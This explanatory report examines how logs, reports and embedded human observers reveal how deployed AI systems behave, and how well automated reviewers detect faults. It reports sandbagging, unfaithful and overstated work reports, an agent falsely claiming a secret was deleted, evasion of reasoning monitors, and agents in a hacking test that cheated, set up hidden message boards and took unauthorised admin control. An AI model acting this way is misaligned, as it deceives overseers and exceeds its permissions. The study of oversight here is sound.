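# Embedded human observers and logs as evidence of how deployed AI systems behave

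## What counts as a log, a report and an embedded observer?

A deployed AI system is one that does real work for real users, such as a chatbot that answers a bank's customers or a program that writes code inside the company that built it. Before a release, developers and outside testers run evaluations on such systems, which are prepared questions or scenarios with a way of scoring the responses. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), researchers caution that these tests often cannot predict how a system will behave in the real world. Finding that out requires evidence from actual use.

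Evidence of how a deployed AI system behaves comes in three kinds. A log is a record that software makes automatically while the system runs. A report is an account that an interested party writes afterwards. Direct observation is what a person who was there writes down. Logs are cheap and accumulate by the hundred thousand, whereas an observer has to be paid and sees perhaps a few dozen sessions a day. A hospital, regulator or AI company therefore needs to know what an observer finds that the logs do not contain.

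### Logs

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, their guide with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and six other organisations, lists the user's messages, the system's instructions, the model's responses, the commands it sends to other software and what comes back, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. It also includes scores from earlier analyses. A narrower definition without those scores is more useful for comparing logs with human observers, because it keeps other people's judgements out of the log.

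A transcript is the part of a log that shows one session step by step. In some systems it includes a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, give these traces special weight because they often contain signs of what a model is about to do before it acts. Agents are AI systems that use tools such as a web browser or a database to carry out a task over many steps. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what input an agent received, because its instructions come from several places. In a deployed system, some may come from the company that built the model and some from the business that uses it.

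Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, based one study of its coding tool on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. No team could read that many transcripts closely, so researchers use automated reviewers, which are language models or simpler programs that flag specified kinds of behaviour in logs. Dubois and colleagues call them scanners. Their simplest example searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" to find sessions in which an agent had refused its task. It found a few refusals but missed those worded differently.

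A transcript accurately records what the system wrote, but what the system wrote may be false. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the session ends. A flight-booking agent may write at the end of a session that it has booked the flight, but confirming this requires checking the airline's database for a reservation.

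### Reports

That closing sentence is a report, written by the AI system and recorded in a log. Users who complain, operators (the businesses that run a system for their own purposes) and the companies that build the models also write reports. In all of these reports, the writer chose what to include.

Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, a fridge with an iPad attached. TIME's *Anthropic Let Claude Run a Shop. Things Got Weird* reports that the model told one employee in writing that it was at the vending machine, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, and would stay until 10:30. This was obviously false, since Claude has no body. A false statement that a supplier had confirmed a delivery would have been harder to catch, and the two statements would look equally confident in a transcript.

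People's reports can be unreliable even when they are honest. A staff member may sincerely believe that a tool doubles her output and be wrong. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic drew on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and concluded that the survey results offered little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions. It also cited its own earlier research showing that people find it difficult to give well-calibrated estimates in such surveys.

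### One session, three kinds of evidence

A hypothetical hospital has a booking assistant, a chatbot that can read and change the appointment database. Patients use it at home or at a terminal in the entrance hall. One patient at the terminal wants to move her knee appointment from Tuesday to later in the week. The assistant finds a slot on Thursday at 9:40 at the hospital's second site, across town, and moves the booking. It displays a confirmation with the day, time and site name. She types her thanks and leaves.

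The log of this session contains her messages, the hospital's standing instructions to the assistant, the list of free slots, the command that moved the booking and the confirmation, with a timestamp for each step. A reader can tell from the log that she asked for a change and that the database accepted the change the assistant made.

The first report is the line the assistant adds to the patient's file, "appointment moved at patient's request, patient informed." The second is the hospital's end-of-month count of successful bookings, which includes the session. If the patient later writes to complain, her letter will be a third report.

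Meanwhile, a researcher who has been sitting in the entrance hall watches the patient skim the confirmation and hears her tell her husband that they will be back here on Thursday. The researcher asks which building she means, and the patient points at the floor. The patient will go to the wrong place, even though nothing in the log is wrong and the line in the file is true in the sense that the name of the other site was on the screen.

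Her answer is, strictly, another account by an interested party. It is better evidence than a complaint made three weeks later because the researcher chose the question and could immediately compare the reply with what was on the screen. But the researcher cannot see the commands that the assistant sends to the database. If the assistant had also cancelled the patient's eye appointment, the transcript would contain the command, but the researcher would not have known about it.

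### Four kinds of people near a system

An embedded observer is a person who takes up a post where people use or build an AI system, in order to record how it behaves. Many other people are there for different reasons, which affect what they notice.

Users and operators are the most numerous embedded observers. A user sees her own sessions and knows better than anyone what she wanted from them. An operator can usually see many sessions and their consequences, such as an unfilled appointment or an angry phone call. Neither is there to keep a record, since a patient wants an appointment and the hospital's staff have a hospital to run. Users also influence the system's behavior for their own ends. In Anthropic's shop, the customers were employees who persuaded the model to give them discount codes by appealing to fairness, so a customer's account of the shop would come from someone who had benefited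 from the discounts. As a joke, they also got the model to stock tungsten cubes. It ordered around 40 and sold most of them at a loss. According to TIME, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 in about a month.

A safety monitor watches a system and must step in when it goes wrong. Safety drivers in self-driving test cars do this, and a pharmacist who approves each prescription that an AI system drafts does similar work. Monitors see the system live, along with its surroundings, such as the street or the ward. But their main job is to prevent harm, so note-taking comes second. Stepping in also removes some of the evidence, because once the driver has braked, nobody can be certain what the car would have done.

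Field researchers, such as anthropologists or specialists in how hospitals work, can give observation their full attention. They can follow a patient out of the door, or notice that the receptionists keep a paper list because they distrust the assistant. A university or grant funder typically pays them and expects publications. They also need the host's permission to stay, which gives them a reason to write tactfully. Unless the host also gives them the logs, they know the system only from the outside.

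An embedded evaluator comes from an outside organisation and works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to admit such people. The most extensive arrangement is Anthropic's with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks.

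The METR team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. The lack of customer data considerably limits the evidence it can gather about deployed systems. If the invented hospital ran its assistant on Claude, its patients' transcripts would presumably count as customer data, and the evaluators could not read them. They can closely study how the company trains its models and uses them internally.

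Evaluators differ in who pays them and what other business they have with the company they evaluate. METR states that it accepts no compensation for this work, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens to use their models. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with significant other commercial ties to a laboratory should be an embedded evaluator.

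### Evidence that arrives and evidence that someone goes to find

Logs and embedded observers overlap as sources of evidence, because embedded evaluators spend much of their day reading logs. According to Tom's Guide, METR proposes to investigate incidents by examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour.

It is more useful to distinguish evidence that someone else selects and delivers from evidence that a person can go and look for. METR has worked with both kinds. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, METR lists its nonpublic evidence as existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the February 2026 risk report, it had a version containing five passages that the public version omits, a draft of an internal review, and replies to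 more than two dozen questions. METR could ask for more, but only about things it already had some reason to suspect. Someone who works in the building and has a login can open a transcript that nobody thought to send, or overhear a complaint about a monitoring tool.

An evaluator may not be allowed to publish everything it learns. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms of OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

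Similarly, at the hospital, a researcher who is allowed to pull any transcript whenever she wants is in a stronger position than an inspector who receives fifty transcripts that the hospital chose, even if both of them only read.

### Validity, reliability, sensitivity and precision

A method is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated. Two people who read the same transcript should reach the same verdict, and so should an automated reviewer that reads it twice. For matters of taste, such as whether a reply was rude, Dubois and colleagues recommend using several human raters and measuring how much they agree.

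A method is valid if it measures what its users think it measures. A reliable method, which gives the same result when repeated, can still be invalid. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an AI agent serves a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database and has to follow company policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that the agent completes on every one of several attempts. The researchers read the logs and found that 25 of the 50 tasks were defective. Some had an official answer that contradicted the policy, and others had ambiguous instructions or faulty data or grading. Without those tasks, the average score of 13 agents over five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

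A test can also measure something real that does not carry over to ordinary use. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 of the sound tasks, in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break policy, and counted how often the agent gave way. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give way. The overall score would have been a poor guide for an airline with insistent passengers. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test.

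Sensitivity and precision apply to any method that raises alarms. Sensitivity (which machine-learning researchers call recall) is the share of real faults that the method finds. Precision is the share of its alarms that identify real faults. Suppose a batch of transcripts contains ten faults, and an automated reviewer raises 40 alarms, eight of them correct. Its sensitivity is 8/10, or 80 percent, and its precision is 8/40, or 20 percent.

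Whether precision or sensitivity deserves more effort depends on the fault. For rare and serious faults, such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise designing the search to miss as little as possible, because people can easily check a handful of alarms by hand. Sensitivity is harder to measure than precision, which requires only rechecking the alarms. To find what a reviewer missed, someone has to examine sessions it passed as clean, and Dubois and colleagues tell researchers to sample those too.

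### Two faults in the hospital

Suppose now that the invented booking assistant handles 100,000 sessions a month and has two faults.

In Fault A, the assistant cancels an appointment that nobody asked it to cancel. This happens once in 10,000 sessions, or about ten times a month. The transcript shows the cancel command with no request before it. Real agents make mistakes of this type. Kirgis and colleagues collect cases of them, including some in which agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

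In Fault B, the patient leaves with a mistaken idea of what the assistant booked, like the woman with the knee appointment. This happens once in 50 sessions, about 2,000 times a month, and nothing in the transcript shows it. Two careful readers would agree that such a session went well, so their verdict would be reliable but wrong. Log reading therefore has zero sensitivity for Fault B, however many transcripts are read. An observer in the entrance hall who asks each patient one question would probably find a case within days, but could sit there for years without coming across Fault A.

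The rates are made up, and the example doesn't establish which fault does more harm. One lost cancer scan may matter more than a great many trips to the wrong building. The example also separates the two faults more sharply than real cases would. Some confused patients type a follow-up question that reveals their confusion, and some cancellations look unrequested only because the patient phoned the hospital that morning to cancel.

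## What do logs and reports leave out?

The transcript of the knee appointment contained every step the booking assistant took. Real logs are often less complete, because a session involves several programs, not all of them keep records, and somebody decides in advance what to store and for how long.

### The layers of a log

Kirgis and colleagues divide the log of an agent's test run into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution is the loop in which the model writes something, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating this until it finishes or hits a limit. Outputs are the final answer and its grade. The division also works for deployed systems, although few of them have their outputs formally graded.

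The inputs include instructions from several places, so the hospital can store the ones it wrote for the booking assistant but may never see the model maker's. Suppose the assistant cancels a patient's old appointment whenever it makes a new one. Without the instructions, a reader cannot tell whether the hospital asked for this or the assistant is faulty. The same problem arises with reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the execution steps may be enough to show what an agent can do, but classifying something as reward hacking also requires the full instructions and constraints.

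A model often starts a task by writing out its reasoning, but Dubois and colleagues note that this reasoning trace is available only for some models and set-ups. In a test that Kirgis and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly to avoid being penalized for performing too well. Without that passage, a deliberately wrong answer would look like a lack of knowledge.

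Tool calls are the commands the model sends to other software and the replies it gets back. Dubois and colleagues list the replies, file operations and network requests among the things that logs of agents only sometimes include. The replies matter because the agent acts on them. In AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful requests, some of the replies were error messages containing a file path with the word "benchmark", so the model could work out that it was in a test. Researchers noticed this only later, and they could not have noticed it from a log that left out the replies.

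Environment state is the condition of everything the agent works on, such as the appointment database or a program's files. A log usually contains the changes the agent asked for and whatever it happened to look at, so a reader has to infer the rest. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations between software developers and coding agents. One agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The log showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded, but nobody checked for the file afterwards. The researchers accepted the claim because that command normally creates the file, but the automated reviewer they had built flagged it as unsupported.

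Such an inference is often impossible. Yang and colleagues collected 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then conceded. They could not classify 56 of them (14 percent) because the records did not show the state of the work.

Finally, logs and reports can leave out how a result was graded. Kirgis and colleagues recommend logging what the grader received, the scoring rules and the decision, because graders vary too, particularly when the grader is a language model. In ordinary use, the nearest equivalent to a grade is a customer's rating or a flag that marks a request as resolved. If the hospital changes its definition of a successful booking in March and keeps only the monthly totals, nobody can tell from them in June whether the assistant has improved.

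### Events outside the software

Logs omit much of what people do with a system's output. In one case from Yang and colleagues, a coding agent rebuilt a plugin, tested it against a stand-in for the real program and reported that it should now start normally. When the user tried it, it hung. The log contains this failure only because the user returned to the same session and complained. If the user had given up or repaired the plugin by hand, the session would have ended with a passed test and a confident message. Studies that find faults through complaints therefore miss those that users did not notice or did not bother to type out.

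People also help AI systems in ways that are hard to see in a log. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break several AI agents that had email accounts, access to a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The agents' scheduled tasks frequently failed to start, and someone would restart the job or message the agent to check its email. Most of the actions that looked autonomous therefore involved some human help. A person who read only a record of the agents' actions could easily have overestimated their independence.

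An agent's actions can also have consequences that appear only outside its log. Acquaintances outside the lab told the team that someone else's agent had put one of the team's agents on an "arrests" list for credential theft.

### Actions through channels that nobody logged

An agent that can send email, post messages and run commands leaves records with several companies and on several machines, but its owner's log may cover only one of these places. When the agents in *Agents of Chaos* could not fix setup problems, the researchers had other coding agents repair the virtual machines directly. Those repairs changed what the original agents could do, but would not normally appear in the original agents' transcripts.

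A single command can also set off events that the agent never sees. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) describes experiments on module shadowing, in which someone gives a file the same name as a software library and puts it where a program will look first. An ordinary command then runs the planted code instead of the library. The transcript may show only that command, so the researchers relied on file system logs that were independent of the agent.

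### Deleted, filtered and withheld records

Those independent logs also preserved evidence after agents had removed it from their workspaces. In one trial, the model GPT-5.6 Luna deleted a marker file showing that the planted code had run. In another, it overwrote the marker with a summary of its task. Someone who inspected only the finished workspace could not have told whether the code had run. This may not have been concealment, because agents also remove stray files when tidying up.

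The agents in *Agents of Chaos* could edit all the files that held their memories and operating instructions, including their daily notes. A record that the system can rewrite should count as a report, even if it is called a log.

People remove records too. Dubois and colleagues filtered out incomplete runs before their analysis, which makes sense when comparing how well models do on finished tasks. But in a deployed system, a session that broke off halfway may be the one that most needs investigating. Sampling can also leave out important sessions. Suppose the hospital saves money by storing one session in a hundred. Its assistant makes about ten unrequested cancellations a month, so the hospital would keep plenty of routine bookings but a transcript of only about one such cancellation every ten months.

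Privacy is a better reason to leave things out, and Dubois and colleagues list removing personal information as a step in preparing a set of logs. But personal details are sometimes the evidence an analyst needs. For example, a patient's address might show that the assistant had sent her to a site two hours from her home. Kirgis and colleagues propose combining anonymisation with controlled access to transcripts for independent evaluators.

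### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for high-risk AI systems, including those that screen job applicants and those that serve as safety components of some regulated products. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring of the system once it is in use.

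For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, Article 12 also requires logs to record the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. It contains no such list for other high-risk systems, and it does not expressly require anyone to keep a reasoning trace.

Article 19 requires providers, who develop a system or market it under their own name, to keep its automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each duty covers only the logs under that organisation's control. If a person complains in the seventh month, the transcript may therefore already have been deleted.

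The duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The hospital's booking assistant and most coding agents would probably not count as high-risk.

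### Reasoning traces that omit the reason

Even a complete log may not contain the reason for an action. A model's reasoning trace may not match the computation that produced its answer. Researchers call a trace faithful if it states what drove the result. If the booking assistant picks Thursday because that slot is at the top of the list, but writes in its trace that Thursday suits the patient best, nobody could tell from that one transcript that the stated reason wasn't the real one.

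A related property is monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading what the model writes as it works. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had declined in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model has more control over its reasoning trace than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial".

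These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are much better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does in ordinary work. OpenAI considers the model better aligned overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That comparison is fair only if the monitoring was equally sensitive for both models, which is harder to assume when a model writes less incriminating text.

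Some experts are more worried about later models. Fortune (2026) reports on their reaction to Astra's use of looped transformers, which run a model's intermediate results through the same layers repeatedly, so that more of the computation can happen without written words. The experts feared that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. They did not say that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

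An admission in a reasoning trace is still useful evidence. But a trace with nothing suspicious in it is less reassuring than it was for earlier models, so readers have to rely more on the tool calls and the state of the environment. OpenAI stresses the need for auditing methods that go beyond the reasoning trace.

### False and incomplete reports by agents

A researcher asked Ash, an agent in *Agents of Chaos* that belonged to someone else, to keep a fictional password secret, and then emailed it the password. She later asked Ash to delete the email, but it had no tool for doing so. After she pressed it further, Ash wiped the email set-up on its own machine, which removed only its own access to the email, and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner then checked the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. Checking only Ash's machine would have supported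 its claim, since the email had disappeared from there.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how common they are. Yang and colleagues did estimate this, by drawing 500 coding sessions at random, taking one report from each where they could, and comparing it with the log of the work before it. Of the 435 reports they analysed, 162 (37 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 contained three or more.

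The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if it went beyond what the log established. Some of these claims may therefore have been true, and the 37 percent figure does not mean that agents lie in that share of their reports. Some errors are also minor. In a separate part of the study, an agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 instead of 10.

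Exaggerated success was the more common problem in that part of the study. Of the 339 disputed claims the researchers could classify, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the result to the wrong repository. Another reported that a new version of a service was "deployed and healthy", but the health check, though real, was of the old version. In both cases, a manager looking for signs of real work would have found them.

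Reports can also mislead by omission. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), researchers extracted facts about the state of a task from the full record of an agent's work and turned them into questions. The same observer answered these questions both from the full record and from only the accumulated user instructions and agent reports. Across 37 tasks and 4,799 valid questions, the share of facts the observer could recover was 40.7 percentage points lower with only the instructions and reports. Agents revealed far more when someone questioned them directly, which takes little effort but requires knowing what to ask.

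Agents' reports can omit security problems. In the module-shadowing experiments, the planted code ran in 62 trials, but the agents mentioned the problem in only 13 of their final reports. In three of those 13, the agent denied that the code had run, although independent logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 executions. Some agents showed awareness of the problem while working but left it out of their reports. For those trials, the transcript is a better source than the report. Automated reviewers can compare the two at scale, but in the case of Ash's email, somebody had to look in the mailbox.

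### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Companies can have good recordings and still give a false account of what happened. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

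The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise knew and what it told officials. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, draws on interviews with 88 employees and contractors and more than 205,000 documents.

Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes, but it did not show the car dragging the woman. The full recording, 45 seconds from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m. By 3:45, an engineer had deduced from technical data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Staff received no notification that the recording was ready until 6:28, when the rest of the car's data had finished uploading.

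A contractor at the scene had partly understood this hours earlier. He saw blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and photographed the trail. Cruise told him to bring in his phone instead of posting the pictures on the usual internal channel. He believed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures were in the incident database by 2:23 a.m., and more than 100 employees opened that database from 5:11 on. The access records do not show who looked at the pictures.

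According to Cruise, an engineering review found that the car's software had wrongly registered a side impact, which led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote monitoring staff saw that evening. Notes from an internal interview record that one of them saw the pedestrian land on the hood and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two only after Cruise had carried out mass layoffs. One declined an interview and the other did not respond.

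By the morning of 3 October, Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging, but its press team kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. In meetings with regulators and city officials, employees planned to play the full video and wait for questions. Internet problems probably prevented officials in three of the meetings from seeing it clearly and in full, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. A forensic review could not determine which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles.

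Cruise also had to file a written account with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, NHTSA required Cruise to describe events before, during and after the crash. Cruise's report on 3 October left out the dragging. The company sent NHTSA the full video that same day, but a further report ten days after the crash still left out the dragging.

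California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company stopped driving operations nationwide and recalled its software, and its chief executive left. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* notes that Cruise later reached a settlement with the California Public Utilities Commission.

Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and General Motors, interviewed no regulators. In January 2024, it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement.

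## How reliably can misbehaviour be found by reading logs?

The Cruise employees who opened the incident database already knew which crash to look into, but a company whose AI system handles 100,000 sessions a month first has to work out which sessions to examine.

### Building and checking an automated reviewer

Log analysis means searching logs systematically to answer a stated question. Dubois and colleagues divide it into seven steps. A researcher states the purpose, organises the logs in a database, reads some of them, narrows the question, builds an automated reviewer, checks the reviewer's output against human judgements and then uses the results.

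Their worked example uses Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. The agents attempted each puzzle ten times and did worse than expected. The researchers wanted to know whether something had gone wrong with the test before they drew conclusions about the agents' skill.

Reading some low-scoring transcripts revealed that several agents had declined important steps as too dangerous or had stopped halfway. Dubois and colleagues warn that researchers are often tempted to skip this reading. They recommend reading some transcripts chosen at random and others that look odd. For example, an agent that succeeds in very few steps may have found a shortcut, and one that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones is also worth checking.

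The researchers had been asking why agents failed, and now looked only at refusals. A keyword search had missed too many of the refusals, so they had a language model sort transcripts into four categories: an earnest attempt, a partial refusal followed by real progress, avoidance without an open refusal, and persistent refusal. The model had to read whole transcripts, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. They tested it on ten transcripts, then on twenty. It sometimes continued working on the security puzzle instead of grading the agent's attempt, so they rewrote its instructions.

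Automated reviewers may also report something that is not in the transcript, overlook material in the middle of a long one, or favour the output of models similar to themselves. Dubois and colleagues suggest splitting up long transcripts and making the reviewer cite the passages it relies on. Anyone who changes the reviewer model has to validate the whole set-up again.

To validate the model reviewer, a researcher labelled transcripts by hand and compared the labels with the reviewer's. On 400 samples, the reviewer had an F1 score of 0.998 for whether the agent had refused. F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and a perfect score is 1. The reviewer also chose the right one of the four categories 99 percent of the time. The guide's description of the test names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model produced these results.

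This is probably close to the best an automated reviewer can do, because agents usually make a refusal obvious. Dubois and colleagues describe current reviewers as promising for explicit signs of misbehaviour and less dependable for subtle ones. During validation, they also found agents that had abandoned a puzzle by claiming it was unsolvable. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include such cases and ran the reviewer again on the same validation set. Kirgis and colleagues advise doing the final check on transcripts that weren't used to write the definitions, because definitions can fit the examples they were based on but work less well on others.

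### Accuracy on the airline test

Kirgis and colleagues used a similar procedure to find the 25 defective tasks in τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test on which the average score nearly doubled once those tasks were removed. They started with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5 percent of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively worse. If the best agents in particular fail a task, its answer key may well be wrong.

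The researchers then gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the transcripts of failed attempts, along with the airline's policy and the answer key. Each model had to check first whether the agent had broken the policy, and then whether it had ignored the customer's request. The model could attribute the failure to the task only if the agent had done neither, and it had to cite evidence. Finally, the researchers checked every task by hand. They found nine tasks whose official answer contradicted the policy, eight with ambiguous instructions and eight with errors in the database or the grading. In one task, the passenger's date of birth in the answer key differed from the one the agent had looked up.

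A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks by hand. The table compares the Amazon team's results and those of the two models with the hand check by Kirgis and colleagues.

| Checker | Tasks flagged | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team, by hand | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

GPT-5 missed two of the 25 defective tasks and wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound ones. Sonnet 4.5 missed one defective task and wrongly flagged nine sound ones.

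Some of these apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as a defect. The two human teams reached the same verdict on 41 of the 50 tasks. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the Amazon team equally often, and it flagged every task that the Amazon team had flagged. But the models' sensitivity may be overstated, because Kirgis and colleagues did their hand check after obtaining the automated results, which could have influenced their judgements. Dubois and colleagues recommend hiding the reviewer's verdicts from human raters.

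Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that the language model reading the logs may be unreliable, just as a test score may be, so someone would have to evaluate that model too. Having a strong model read very long transcripts several times is also expensive. They reply that looking for one specified behaviour in a finished text is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is a poor agent can still be a competent reader. They also argue that reading existing logs closely is cheaper and more informative than running more tests, and that logs contain information that a pass or fail result does not.

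The last point is convincing, since nobody could have guessed from the score alone that half the tasks were broken. The claim about competent readers needs more qualification, because two strong models following a detailed written procedure wrongly flagged 48 and 36 percent of the sound tasks. The results were trustworthy because people then checked all 50 tasks, which would not be possible with 100,000 sessions.

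### Ten bad cancellations in 100,000 sessions

Half of the airline tasks were defective, but serious faults in a deployed system are usually rare. Precision falls as faults become rarer, even if the reviewer is just as good at telling bad sessions from sound ones.

In the invented hospital, the booking assistant cancels an appointment without a request (Fault A) in about ten of its 100,000 monthly sessions. Suppose an automated reviewer detects 80 percent of these and wrongly flags only 1 percent of sound sessions, a far lower false alarm rate than in the airline test. It would find eight of the ten faulty sessions and wrongly flag about 1,000 of the other 99,990. Its precision, the share of flagged sessions that contain the fault, would therefore be about 0.8 percent (8 of 1,008).

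At three minutes per alarm, checking them all would take a member of staff about 50 hours a month. The hospital might accept that for cancelled cancer scans, but probably not for each of twenty different faults. Staff may also become careless, because there are about 125 false alarms for every real one.

For half of the alarms to be real, the reviewer must wrongly flag no more than about one sound session in 12,500. Proving that it meets this standard requires labelling many sessions. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something never happens in *n* trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. A reviewer that raised no false alarms on 400 sound sessions could therefore have a false-alarm rate as high as about 0.75 percent, or about 750 false alarms a month at the hospital.

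Narrowing the search first helps. A simple program can pick out every session in which the assistant sent a cancel command. If there are 5,000 of these, a reviewer with the same error rates would raise about 50 false alarms alongside its eight correct ones, for a precision of 14 percent. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because the reviewer is most likely to misjudge sessions with a cancellation.

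A second reviewer could recheck the 1,008 alarms. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, about six real cases and ten false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 39 percent. But language models tend to make the same mistakes. On the airline test, GPT-5 also raised at least six of Sonnet 4.5's nine false alarms, when about four would be expected by chance. The sample is small, but the overlap suggests that a second model would help less than the calculation implies.

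The two cancellations that the first reviewer missed are even harder to deal with, because they are among the roughly 99,000 sessions it passed as clean. Someone who read 1,000 of those at random would have only a 2 percent chance of finding either one, so a spot check reveals almost nothing about the reviewer's sensitivity to such a rare fault. Dubois and colleagues suggest searching a larger set of logs or adding synthetic examples. The hospital could insert 50 synthetic sessions with unrequested cancellations and count how many the reviewer found, although synthetic faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

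### Who noticed the Hugging Face attack?

Even a correct alarm is useful only if somebody understands it and acts on it. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test by OpenAI rather than in ordinary use. To measure the models' full hacking ability, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. But the agents were acting on another company's real systems, and they left an enormous number of records.

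The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI reports that no model has correctly solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators think some are impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead. They were supposed to work alone, but OpenAI gave them all access to an internal store of software packages, where they began leaving messages for one another.

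OpenAI's later investigation traced the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run asked for a missing file. Around 26 May, before any alarm went off, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents accessing the internet without permission, but the board stayed in use.

On 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents' heavy traffic later made the store unavailable, which set off another alert on 5 July. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. OpenAI took it offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and built a new store. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents started a new message board.

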